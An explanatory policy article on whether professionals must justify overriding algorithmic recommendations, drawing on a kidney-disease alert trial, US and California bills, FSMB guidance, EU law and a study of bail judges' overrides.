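# Overriding an algorithm's recommendation: should professionals have to give a reason?

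## What does it mean to override a recommendation, and what can be asked of the person who does?

Many professionals now make decisions with advice from software. A doctor opens a patient's chart and sees a suggested drug. An insurance reviewer sees a suggested answer on whether the plan should pay for a treatment. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has a risk assessment, and a child-welfare caseworker has a score for each new report. These people can usually decline the advice, but there is disagreement over whether they should have to give a reason when they do.

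Opponents of requiring a reason argue that professionals should be able to decline advice as easily as accept it, since they are responsible for the case and often know things about it that the software does not. They also argue that having to explain an override pushes people to follow the tool against their own judgment. Supporters argue that overriding a recommendation can seriously harm someone else, and that without a stated reason nobody can check the decision for error or prejudice, or find out where the tool is wrong.

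In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the American union National Nurses United argues from the first side's premises that nurses must have the right to exercise their clinical expertise. Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2025) make a more technical version of the second side's case in *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, a report for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. They want reasons in a common format so that developers can find faults in a tool's logic and health systems can find obstacles such as a shortage of time.

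### Predictions, recommendations and overrides

A tool's recommendation names an action, such as "admit" or "release", whereas a prediction gives a probability or a score. A professional overrides a recommendation by deciding against it in a particular case.

Strictly speaking, then, nobody can override a prediction. A judge who releases a defendant with a predicted 30% chance of missing a court date has not contradicted the prediction. She overrides a recommendation only if the court has adopted a rule that defendants above, say, 25% should stay in custody. The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025), a bill on health care, defines the term more broadly to include any decision "contrary to such output", whether or not the output is a recommendation.

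*Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper, argues that any system that recommends a course of action depends on a value judgment. To turn a risk score into advice about detention, somebody has to decide how much risk of a missed hearing justifies a week in jail. A judge may therefore accept the tool's estimate and still reject its advice. Her reason would be that she weighs the risk against the jail time differently, which is a different kind of objection from "the data are out of date".

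The wording of a recommendation also affects whether people follow it. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) gave 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line and asked whether to send medical help or the police. They randomly varied the race and religion of the man in crisis. Without software advice, neither group treated the men differently by race or religion. Other participants got advice from a deliberately biased model. When the advice read "you should call for police help", the odds that a clinician called the police were about 1.5 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and the disparity was similar for Muslim men. When the same model only flagged the call for risk of violence, the disparity disappeared. This was a web survey about invented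 callers, and the clinicians' results were barely statistically significant. Still, the findings fit the argument of McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, that a recommendation can become a default that people are reluctant to depart from.

Regulators have also had trouble drawing this line. In 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote that software that gives a risk score for a specific disease provides a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output. The FDA dropped that statement from the 2026 version of its guidance, as FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* points out.

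That guidance concerns clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians alerts, scores or recommendations about a patient. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) repeats a broad official description of the category, which includes computerised reminders, order sets for a given condition and diagnostic aids. Such software may use a trained model or apply fixed rules that a person could work through by hand.

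A doctor who dismisses a drug recommendation because her patient is allergic has overridden it, but the tool keeps running. The next patient gets the same kind of advice, and the next doctor has to decide again. Suspension means switching the tool off for every case of some kind, such as one condition, patient group, site or region, though it may still run elsewhere. A hospital that turns the recommendation off for all patients under a specialist's care has suspended it, and that decision also applies to patients nobody has examined yet.

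### What an institution can ask

The possible demands run, from lightest to heaviest, roughly as follows.

| Demand | What the professional has to do | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No record | Nothing | The decision itself |
| Automatic log | Nothing; the software stores the event | Who declined what, and when |
| Optional comment | Write something, or close the box | Remarks from those who cared to write |
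| Reason from a list | Click a ready-made reason | A tally of reasons |
| Free-text reason | Type an explanation | The professional's own words |
| Second signature | Get a colleague or superior to agree | Two names on the decision |
| Hard stop | Wait until someone else approves or a condition is met | A record of the block and of how it ended |

A reason requirement is a rule that whoever overrides a recommendation must state why, by choosing from a list or writing free text. It is called an accountable justification when the prompt asks for a written reason and places it in the record, where colleagues can see it. A countersignature can be a check after the event, but if the order has to wait for it, it is also a hard stop. MeriTalk reported that Senator Edward Markey, who introduced the Right to Override Act, said at a Senate hearing that some nurses cannot override decision software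 without permission.

The amount of typing a demand requires is a poor guide to how burdensome it feels. Deviation cost is whatever a professional personally bears for an override, including time, blame, discipline and legal exposure. An automatic log takes none of the professional's time, but it produces override data, which are records of who followed or declined the tool's recommendations and when. If a manager uses those data to rank staff by their override rates, the deviation cost can be far higher than if staff only had to type a reason.

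Hospital researchers use coarser terms and don't all define them the same way. In *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders*, a passive alert needs only an acknowledgement, a soft stop lets the doctor carry on but requires a reason, and a hard stop prevents the order. *Interventions to improve appropriateness of laboratory testing in the intensive care unit* allows for soft stops that don't require a reason. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* counts some blocks as hard stops even though they lift once the doctor has called a pharmacist or a specialist. A reader who sees the term "hard stop" in a study should check what the user could do next.

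### A reason now, or an answer later

Professionals could have a duty to record a reason at the time of every override, or only a duty to give one if somebody asks. Suppose a doctor dismisses an alert in March and the patient has a stroke in November. The family, the hospital or a court may want to know why she dismissed it, and she may owe them an answer even though the software didn't require her to enter a reason.

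Having to write down a reason takes a little time at every override, including the hundreds that nobody will ever query, whereas having to answer later takes time only in the contested cases. Professionals may still worry about being asked about the others.

Reasons recorded at the time and explanations given later also provide different evidence. A reason recorded in March predates the stroke, while an explanation given in November comes from someone who knows the outcome, has had time to prepare a defence and may have forgotten the original reason. But a few words typed to dismiss a prompt may be less informative than a considered account given with the chart open. Only reasons that staff record routinely can be counted across thousands of cases and used to fix the tool.

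Much of the dispute depends on this difference. Someone can oppose compulsory reasons and still think professionals should sometimes have to explain themselves. The U.S. Senate bill, for example, would bar employers from sharing override data on identifiable professionals, except in malpractice cases and when the employer is informing a patient about a decision in their care. That might be enough for someone who wants reasons mainly so that individuals can be held to account, but not for someone who wants them as data about the tool.

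### Two ways to go wrong

A professional who receives a recommendation can make two errors, declining good advice or following bad advice. Researchers call the tendency towards the first error algorithm aversion, which *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) describes as avoiding an algorithm's recommendation even when the algorithm performs better. The tendency towards the second is over-reliance. Over-adherence, a narrower fault, means following a recommendation that the professional's own information gave her good grounds to decline. A professional who follows bad advice has not over-adhered if nothing she could see would have revealed the mistake.

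*Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which the same people rely on an algorithm too much when their own insight is worth more, and too little when it is worth less. Outside medicine, the results of overriding are just as mixed. According to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), judges in several US jurisdictions frequently override recommendations to release defendants, which raises detention rates, while child-welfare staff using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool overrode many of its errors.

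Any rule that only makes overriding harder will lead professionals to decline fewer good recommendations but follow more bad ones. In an invented example, a tool issues 900 good recommendations and 100 bad ones. Professionals decline 90 of the good ones and 60 of the bad ones. They have therefore made 130 errors, 90 by declining good advice and 40 by following bad advice. The institution then adds a tiresome form, and a third of the overrides disappear, good and bad alike. Professionals now decline 60 good recommendations and follow 60 bad ones, so the total falls to 120 errors.

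The form slightly reduces the number of errors, but it can still increase the total harm. Suppose that following bad advice does twice as much harm as declining good advice. The harm was then 90 + 80 = 170 before the form and is 60 + 120 = 180 after it. So the case for a burden depends on how often overrides are right and which error does more harm, and neither can be inferred from the override rate. If overriding is made easier instead, professionals follow less bad advice but decline more good advice. A rule avoids this trade-off only if it discourages bad overrides more than good ones, as requiring a reason might if having to write it made people think.

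Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania and his colleagues tested a prescribing alert that came close to a hard stop. It was very effective at changing what doctors ordered, but it also delayed treatment for four patients who needed a drug immediately. Strom said in Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* that putting the alert in place "actually hurt people".

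### One prompt in detail: the kidney disease alert

*Clinical Decision Support for Hypertension Management in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Samal, Kilgallon and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of an alert in 15 primary care practices linked to Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The patients had chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure, a combination associated with worse kidney outcomes.

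The alert applies guideline rules rather than a trained model. It checks laboratory results for kidney disease, looks for a systolic pressure above 140 at the current visit and at least once in the previous two years, and then checks the medication list. For example, if a patient already takes 5 mg of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, it recommends 10 mg. The alert also displays the criteria that triggered it, so a doctor can see exactly why it appeared. That is not always possible with a trained model, which limits how far the results carry over to such models.

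The box opened as soon as the doctor opened the chart, with orders for the drug and a blood test already ticked. The doctor could accept, click "remind me next visit", or override. Only the override required a reason, chosen from a list of five with room for a comment.

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the alert fired 1,243 times. Doctors overrode it 742 times (59.6%) and deferred it 182 times (14.6%). Subtracting these from the total does not give the number of acceptances, because a doctor could place an order and pick an override reason in the same box, and the study counts both actions. The override rate is not unusual, as *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites a range of 49 to 96% for drug safety alerts.

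In 283 of the overrides the doctor promised to repeat the blood pressure measurement, in 188 to review the chart and in 179 to discuss the matter with the patient. Another 11 chose a different dose and 81 picked "other". So in 88% of overrides the recorded reason was a promise to do something first, and did not dispute the advice. Samal and colleagues infer that the doctors had read the alert and had sound clinical grounds for waiting. They may be right, but the counts are also consistent with doctors clicking "will review chart" just to get past a box that was in their way before the visit had begun.

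The 98 free-text comments are more varied. One doctor reported that the patient had suffered angioedema, a dangerous swelling, on that class of drug. Another wrote that the patient did not have kidney disease, and others said that a specialist was in charge. One typed only "x", and another demanded, in capitals, the removal of an alert that prevented the start of a visit.

Samal and colleagues call this design a hard stop because the doctor had to respond before going on. But nobody else had to approve anything, so the burden was only that of picking a reason from a list. They also call it an accountable justification, although one click was enough. Doctors could avoid giving a reason by deferring the alert, and in 18 cases the doctor deferred it again at a later visit, which the researchers concede may have been a workaround. Doctors also seem to have signed orders by mistake in four cases,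 and one patient wrote in after finding losartan, a drug he or she had never taken, on the medication list.

Although doctors often overrode the alert, it changed treatment. Doctors who saw it ordered what it recommended for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% in the comparison group, though they often placed the order outside the alert box. Over six months, systolic pressure fell by an average of 14.6 mm Hg with the alert and 11.7 mm Hg without it, but the share of patients whose blood pressure was under control did not differ significantly. The separate effect of requiring a reason is unknown, because the same doctors also had the pre-ticked orders and had received an email asking them to pledge to follow the recommendations.

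## Who has to give a reason today?

As of December 2026, few rules require professionals to give a reason for overriding an algorithm's recommendation. The clearest request for a written reason is in guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), an association of the American bodies that license and discipline doctors. That guidance is not binding by itself. Outside medicine, Kentucky has required judges to explain some departures from a risk tool's advice. Most other rules either protect professionals' ability to override and let employers decide whether staff must explain why, or require reasons for any decision that hurts someone, such as a refusal to pay for treatment, whatever the software advised.

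### The Right to Override Act

The U.S. Senate bill would require any hospital, clinic or health plan that uses decision software to have a policy letting its professionals override it "in a timely manner". Professionals could override the software if they judged at the time that doing so was appropriate for the patient, or if the law, including civil rights law, required it. They would not have to show that the software was wrong. The bill covers software that follows clinical guidelines as well as trained models, so it would cover the kidney disease alert in the Boston trial.

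The bill doesn't require a nurse to give a reason for an override, but it lets her employer ask for one. Having to choose from a list of five reasons would probably still leave the override timely, but having to wait for a supervisor's permission probably would not. It is harder to predict what would happen to a nurse who overrides a recommendation and then refuses to give a reason. The bill bars employers from punishing the override, but the hospital could reply that it is punishing her for the refusal.

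The ban on retaliation covers dismissal and demotion, but also a heavier work schedule, a poor performance review and the loss of a doctor's right to admit patients. The Department of Labor could fine an employer up to $76,987 per violation, and up to ten times as much for repeat violations. The professional could also sue, and a court could award $5,000 to $20,000 for each act of retaliation in addition to her actual losses. An employer could not use an arbitration clause to keep such a case out of court.

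The bill limits the sharing of override data, but a hospital could still log every override and review how well the tool performs. It would also have to consider staff feedback about outputs so often wrong or biased that people keep overriding them. The bill does not define sharing, so it is unclear whether a ward manager who opens a report on one nurse's overrides would be breaking the rule. The exception for litigation covers administrative cases about negligence or any violation of law, which suggests that the data could reach a licensing board.

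The bill would protect professionals only from their employers, not from malpractice or negligence claims over care they provided by overriding a tool. A doctor might therefore want to write down her reason even though the bill does not require it, because she may need it in court.

The bill gives insurance reviewers the same protection as clinicians. It applies to people who decide what a health plan covers, including decisions on prior authorisation, which is the plan's approval of a treatment in advance. A reviewer could not lose her job for approving a scan that the software had advised refusing.

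Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill on 9 October 2025, and it went to the Senate health committee the same day. At the end of August 2026, the bill's U.S. Senate history showed no further action. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### What American medical boards expect

FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) recommends a written reason only when a doctor departs from AI advice. The doctor "should document the rationale behind the deviation" and be ready to defend the decision if the patient fares badly. A doctor who follows the advice should just "be prepared to provide a rationale".

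FSMB also wants the patient's record to show how the doctor used or will use the tool's output, even when she follows its advice. But a doctor who follows the advice can note that she saw and accepted it without saying why, so overriding still takes more writing.

FSMB also says that a doctor's reason for disagreeing with a tool should generally be that following it would not meet the standard of care. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) defines that standard as the skill, knowledge and care that other reasonably careful doctors would ordinarily show in similar circumstances. FSMB's rule is narrower than the Senate bill's test. Suppose two blood-pressure drugs both meet the standard of care and the tool recommends one, but the patient has taken the other before and prefers it. Under the Senate bill, it would be enough that the doctor judges the patient's preferred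 drug appropriate for her. The doctor would struggle to find an acceptable reason under FSMB's rule, because the recommended drug also meets the standard, though the word "generally" leaves room for exceptions.

The guidance is also hard to apply to complex trained models. FSMB accepts that a doctor may be unable to explain step by step how such a model reached its advice, and it does not want boards to ban these tools. It still expects her to give a reasonable interpretation of how the model got there, and to explain why following or ignoring the advice meets the standard of care. She can usually explain her own decision from the patient's chart, but her explanation of the model may be little better than a guess.

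It is also unclear when the duty begins. FSMB places it on a doctor who "chooses to use AI". That wording fits a doctor who types a question into a diagnostic program better than one whose hospital has installed a tool that pops up on her screen unprompted.

According to Law360, delegates from the country's 70 medical boards voted for the guidance at FSMB's annual meeting. Its provisions are recommendations, and each state board decides what to do with them. They could still matter in a disciplinary case because FSMB presents them as existing professional duties applied to new tools. Boards already discipline doctors for poor record-keeping, which was the basis for 6% of all disciplinary actions between 2015 and 2019. A board could treat a missing explanation for an override as an inadequate record without a new law.

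In May 2026, FSMB set up a workgroup to write a report and draft recommendations or model guidelines for state boards. The group will focus on tools that perform clinical functions with little or no direct supervision by a doctor (*Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). It will also identify best practices on documentation, so it could keep the 2024 request for written reasons, drop it, or extend it to doctors who follow a tool's advice.

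In a letter to FSMB published by Public Citizen (2026), eleven organisations ask that boards require documents showing when clinicians "intervene, override, or reject AI outputs". They also want each record to show what information the system relied on, what it recommended and how the clinician responded. They fear that doctors who nominally supervise these systems will approve whatever the software produces. A record of overrides would at least show whether anyone ever disagreed, although a low number could also mean that the tool is good. The organisations do not ask for the clinician's reasons, so an automatic log could meet much of their request, whereas FSMB's guidance requires the doctor to write something.

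### California signs one bill and vetoes another

On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979, which covers the use of AI in clinical decisions at health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Two law firms describe its central duty differently. According to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), these organisations must take reasonable steps to preserve a licensed provider's ability to exercise independent judgment. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) describes the duty as taking reasonable steps to ensure that the provider does exercise it.

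The difference affects whether a hospital might ask for written reasons. If it only has to preserve the ability, it mainly has to avoid interfering, for instance by not making a nurse seek permission before she declines advice. If it has to ensure that staff use their judgment, it may want proof that they considered the advice, such as a written reason. Sheppard ties its narrower wording to a specific subdivision of the new code section, which is some reason to prefer it. Neither firm lists a duty to record reasons or a ban on retaliation among the law's terms.

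AB 1979 bars health facilities from using AI to perform, on its own, clinical functions that require a licence, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing them. The law exempts appointment booking and reminders. The state's medical boards have jurisdiction over doctors who break the law, and Holland & Knight says a violation counts as unprofessional conduct.

AB 1979's definition of clinical decision support changed before the bill reached the governor. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026) records that in April the plan was for AB 1979 to share a definition with a companion bill, AB 2575. That definition covered both generative AI and "automated decision systems", which included tools built on ordinary statistics. The final law covers only AI systems that produce a prediction, recommendation or similar output to aid decisions about diagnosis, treatment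 or the timing of care. California law elsewhere defines AI by its ability to infer from its input how to generate outputs. If the same definition applies here, an alert that follows fixed guideline rules may fall outside AB 1979.

AB 2575 dealt more directly with overrides. It would have protected staff from retaliation, and it would have stopped hospitals and software companies from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden the tool. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed removing two of the stronger provisions in the 9 April version, and the bill's author agreed. One barred employers from using technology to replace a worker's professional judgment. The other declared that employers should not penalise staff for relying in good faith on technology the employer had approved. The author also agreed to drop a requirement to inform patients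 about the tools.

The same amendments narrowed the grounds on which staff could override. The April version would have required employers to tell staff that they could override when they judged it "appropriate for the patient", much as in the Senate bill. The amended notice allowed an override when it was "necessary to meet the applicable standard of care" or to comply with the law. This brought the bill closer to FSMB's view of a good reason, but the bill still did not require anyone to write the reason down.

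The liability clause concerned a defence called superseding cause, in which a defendant argues that someone else's later act broke the link between the defendant's mistake and the harm. Suppose a tool recommends a dangerous dose, a doctor follows it and the patient sues the company that made the tool. The company might argue that it owes nothing because the doctor's failure to override was the true cause. AB 2575 would have barred that argument. The clause would not have made clinicians immune, because the company could still have presented evidence that the doctor shared the blame.

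Newsom vetoed the bill. According to Holland & Knight, he considered its "solely based on" standard of evidence impractical and thought the state's labor commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. The committee had added the word "solely" in response to criticism, so the bill would have protected a worker only if her override, or her reliance on the tool, was the employer's only reason for acting against her.

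The objection about expertise is serious. Suppose a nurse overrides a warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the patient gets worse. The hospital disciplines her, citing poor care, and she complains that she is being punished for the override. To settle the complaint, the commissioner would have to judge the quality of the care. A reason the nurse recorded at the time would provide some evidence, but the commissioner would still lack the expertise to judge the care. Newsom praised the bill's aims and urged the legislature to try again.

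Another law he signed, SB 947, fills a small part of the gap from July 2027. It bars employers from disciplining or dismissing someone based only on software output, and requires a person to corroborate the decision with other evidence. A hospital that used software to score nurses partly on their override rates could not fire a nurse for the score alone. But SB 947 would not stop a manager from punishing a nurse for an override he disliked if he made the decision without software.

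### European rules

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include tools that assess eligibility for public benefits, tools that help judges apply the law, and many medical devices that contain AI. Developers must design these systems so that the person overseeing them can interrupt them and can decide, in any particular situation, not to use them or to disregard, override or reverse their output. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

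The Act does not require the overseer to explain an override. The system must log events automatically, and the organisation must normally keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Article 14 makes it harder to follow a system than to override it in one case, when software identifies somebody remotely, for example from a camera image. Two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although the Act allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

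When a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems seriously affects someone, Article 86 lets that person ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The duty to explain arises only after such a request, and the article does not require anyone to record a reason for every decision. Its wording fits a decision that follows the software better than one that rejects it. If an official overrides a recommendation to grant a benefit, it is debatable whether her refusal is "based on" the output.

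Article 14 does not yet bind anyone in practice. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect that July postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists by name, such as benefits and courts, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

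The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 gives more protection to people who override an algorithm. It covers companies that organise work through an app, such as food delivery or taxi services, and use software to allocate jobs or block accounts. These companies must employ enough people to oversee the software and give them the authority to override its decisions. They may not dismiss or discipline these people for doing that job. For example, if the software blocks a courier's account for suspected fraud and a member of staff sees that the courier's phone had only lost its signal, she can reverse the block without being disciplined or dismissed for it.

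The directive requires the company to give a courier written reasons if it restricts, suspends or closes his account. This applies whether a person agreed with the software or overrode it. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

### Denying insurance coverage

In health insurance, American states have worried mainly about reviewers who follow software recommendations to refuse care. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The software may contribute to the review but may not rely only on data about groups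 of patients.

Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to personally review any denial based on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas went further in 2025, barring companies that review claims from using an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". On a strict reading, a Texas reviewer should never see a software recommendation to deny.

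These laws require an explanation for denying care, whereas FSMB's guidance calls for a doctor to write one when she overrides a recommendation. California requires a health plan to give its clinical reasons when it denies care as medically unnecessary. A reviewer who follows a recommendation to deny must therefore help produce an explanation, while one who overrides it and approves the treatment need not. If software recommends approval and the reviewer refuses, she also owes reasons, but the reason for this requirement is the denial rather than the override.

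There is a good argument for requiring a reason whenever a plan refuses care, because the patient needs to know why in order to appeal, whether or not the software agreed. But such a rule does not show where reviewers think the tool is wrong, since reviewers who override the tool to approve care do not have to explain why. The rule also covers only some patients, because many large American employers pay their staff's medical claims themselves, and federal law generally exempts such plans from state insurance rules.

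The table sets the main rules side by side.

| Rule | When a person may override | Reasons | Records | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Override Act | When she judges it appropriate for the patient, or the law requires it | None required, none forbidden | Employer may log overrides but not share data on identifiable staff, with exceptions | Bill; no action after referral to committee as of August 2026 |
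| FSMB guidance | Generally, when the advice falls below the standard of care | In writing for an override; on request for following | Chart should show how the doctor used the output | Voluntary |
| California AB 1979 | When her independent judgment leads her to | No duty in either law firm's account | No duty to record overrides in either account | Signed; in force from 1 January 2027 |
| California AB 2575 | When the standard of care or the law makes it necessary | None required | Employer would have given staff written details of each tool | Vetoed |
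| EU AI Act, Article 14 | In any particular situation | None for the override; some affected people may ask for an explanation | Automatic logs, normally for at least six months | Law; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Platform Work Directive | When staff who oversee the software find its decision wrong | Written reasons to the worker who loses access | No special record of overrides | Deadline for national laws passed on 2 December 2026 |
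| California SB 1120 | Reviewer must decide on medical necessity herself | Clinical reasons for a denial | No special record of overrides | In force |

### What unions, hospitals and doctors' groups want

The California Nurses Association and the state's Labor Federation sponsored AB 2575. In letters quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they mainly complained that hospitals use AI to score how sick patients are, suggest treatments and assign nurses' work while telling staff little about how the tools function. The bill's author added that employers press staff to defer to the tools, and that staff risk the blame if they follow bad advice. This is why the bill protected staff who follow the tools as well as those who override them. A nurse who can get into trouble either way has reason to choose the option that is easier to defend, even if the other is better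 for the patient.

Unions also want a say in how hospitals choose and run the tools. The U.S. Senate bill would give them one through a committee at each employer, which would meet at least every three months and advise on policy. The committee would have at least as many ordinary staff as managers, and seats for any union that represents the professionals. The bill neither requires nor forbids making professionals give reasons, and it would leave collective bargaining agreements intact. A union could therefore bargain for a contract that lets nurses leave the reason box empty, or one that allows the hospital to use their answers only to improve the tool.

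A coalition that included the California Hospital Association, the California Medical Association and health plans opposed AB 2575. In a letter quoted by the Medical Board of California, the coalition warned of "unworkable disclosure requirements", "perverse liability incentives", and damage to patient safety systems and the oversight of clinical quality. Supporters of override rights should answer the objection about oversight, because a hospital has a duty to patients to step in when a doctor repeatedly declines good advice, and it can't do so unless it may review the doctor's overrides and act on them. The amended bill left the duty to meet the standard of care unchanged in an attempt to allow for this.

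Before the committee removed the ban on replacing professional judgment, technology groups objected to it. They pointed out that software that screens images for tumours already replaces part of a radiologist's judgment, and that radiologists have welcomed it. Oakland Privacy, a group that supported the bill, defended the disclosure rules, arguing that health care is a matter of life and death and that more information is safer than less. It was willing to accept shorter disclosures if they still helped staff and patients decide when a tool was useful.

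Doctors' groups want a different kind of protection. In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) decided to seek laws that shield physicians from liability when they decline to use an AI tool or to follow its recommendation, as NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports. The AMA also wants vendors, manufacturers or distributors, rather than the physician, to be liable when a defective product harms a patient. The California Medical Association opposed AB 2575, even though the bill would have made it harder for vendors to shift blame. The bill's liability clause also applied to whoever selected or deployed the tool, which can be a doctor's own practice.

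The AMA's proposal goes well beyond the Senate bill, which does not change malpractice claims. It also conflicts with FSMB's expectation that a doctor be ready to defend an override that ends badly. If a law based on the proposal protected every override, a patient whose doctor carelessly dismissed a correct warning might have no claim, and the doctor would have less need to record why she dismissed it. If the law protected only overrides that met the standard of care, the doctor would still have to show that hers did, and a reason written at the time would be useful evidence.

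## Are professionals usually right when they override?

In the 1950s the American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a justified override. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The formula does not account for broken legs, so the observer should ignore it and predict that the man will stay at home.

Meehl also warned that people see such exceptions too often. A broken leg is an unusually good reason to depart from a formula, because the observer can be sure of it and it almost determines the outcome. Most reasons are weaker. A judge may think a defendant looks sorry, or a doctor may think a patient is fit for his age. Either impression may be mistaken, and even a correct one may have little to do with whether the defendant comes back to court or the patient recovers.

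The case for free discretion depends partly on how often professionals really know about a broken leg. To measure that, researchers need more than an override rate, such as the one for Kentucky's judges. They also need to know what happened after the overrides, and what would have happened if the professional had followed the advice.

### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) is the most thorough study of this question. The researchers studied judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial, and concluded that 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while 10% did better. Their 2023 working paper of the same title reports the same figures and describes the method in detail. It covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020.

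For each defendant, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. A simple points system calculated the scores from facts such as age, past convictions and pending charges. The tool recommended detention for anyone with the top score for a new arrest, about 16% of defendants, and release for everyone else. Judges detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

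It is hard to tell which of these overrides were mistakes. The court finds out whether a defendant released against the tool's advice comes back, but nobody learns what a defendant detained against its advice would have done. Researchers can't infer this from released defendants with the same score, because judges chose whom to release and may have picked the safer ones.

A judge may also accept every score and override only because she is more lenient or stricter than the tool. Angelova and colleagues set such differences aside by comparing each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked whether those defendants committed more misconduct than the 80% with the lowest scores would have. They defined misconduct as missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends.

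For that comparison, the researchers needed to know what the misconduct rate would have been if all the low-scoring defendants had been released, including the ones judges had locked up. They could estimate it because judges worked in shifts, so whether a defendant came before a strict or a lenient judge was largely chance. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, and their results come close to showing what happens when the whole group goes free. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate for the group against the misconduct rate of those she released, drew a line through the points, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. For the defendants the tool recommended releasing, the line ends at a misconduct rate of 13.8%. They repeated this for other cut-off scores to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate they needed.

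On average, defendants released by judges had a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's at the same release rate. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among released defendants, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. That gap would mean the people judges detained were less likely to commit misconduct than those they released, but it could be due to chance, because the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point.

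The reliability of the 90% figure depends mostly on the extended line. Without it, the researchers could only have assumed the best or the worst about everyone in detention, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%. But the line does not have to be extended far, because at the lower scores at least one judge usually released everybody. When the researchers more cautiously extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and used best and worst cases for the rest, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

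The judges might have cared more about violence than about missed court dates, so the researchers also weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and the share was 91%. They also note that the law allows bail judges in this city to consider only the risk of misconduct. Few other professionals have a single goal that is so easy to measure. A doctor who declines a recommended drug may be weighing a longer life against side effects, and no measure like the misconduct rate can show whether she chose well.

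### What set the better judges apart

Most estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to rank them. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared the judges who very probably did worse than the algorithm with all the other judges. This second group is larger than the 10% in the headline finding and may include some judges who did not beat the algorithm.

The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar scores and records. They also did not differ in years of experience, sex, race, political party or legal training. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. The researchers suggest this may be because police work trains people to decide fast.

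The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Weaker judges were harsher on defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more lenient than the better judges towards defendants whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to a victim, which did predict misconduct. They also set money bail more often, although the reports did not show what defendants could afford. The better judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. In a survey about setting money bail, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic facts such as race, and the better judges gave more to mental health, addiction and money.

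One comparison comes close to what Meehl had in mind. Judges occasionally heard the case of someone who had been released before trial and then arrested for a serious violent crime, such as a killing or a rape. That case had no bearing on the next defendants, and usually a different judge had released the person. Yet over the following four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate barely changed.

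These results make it hard to tell good overriders from bad ones by a simple rule. A court would learn nothing about who overrides better by ranking its judges by override rate. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second (a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise), so skill is real and lasting. But a court would need years of outcomes to measure that skill, and even then many individual results would be unclear.

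Angelova and colleagues stress in the published version that the better judges were more accurate than the algorithm and also produced smaller racial disparities. So treating defendants more equally does not explain the weaker judges' poor results.

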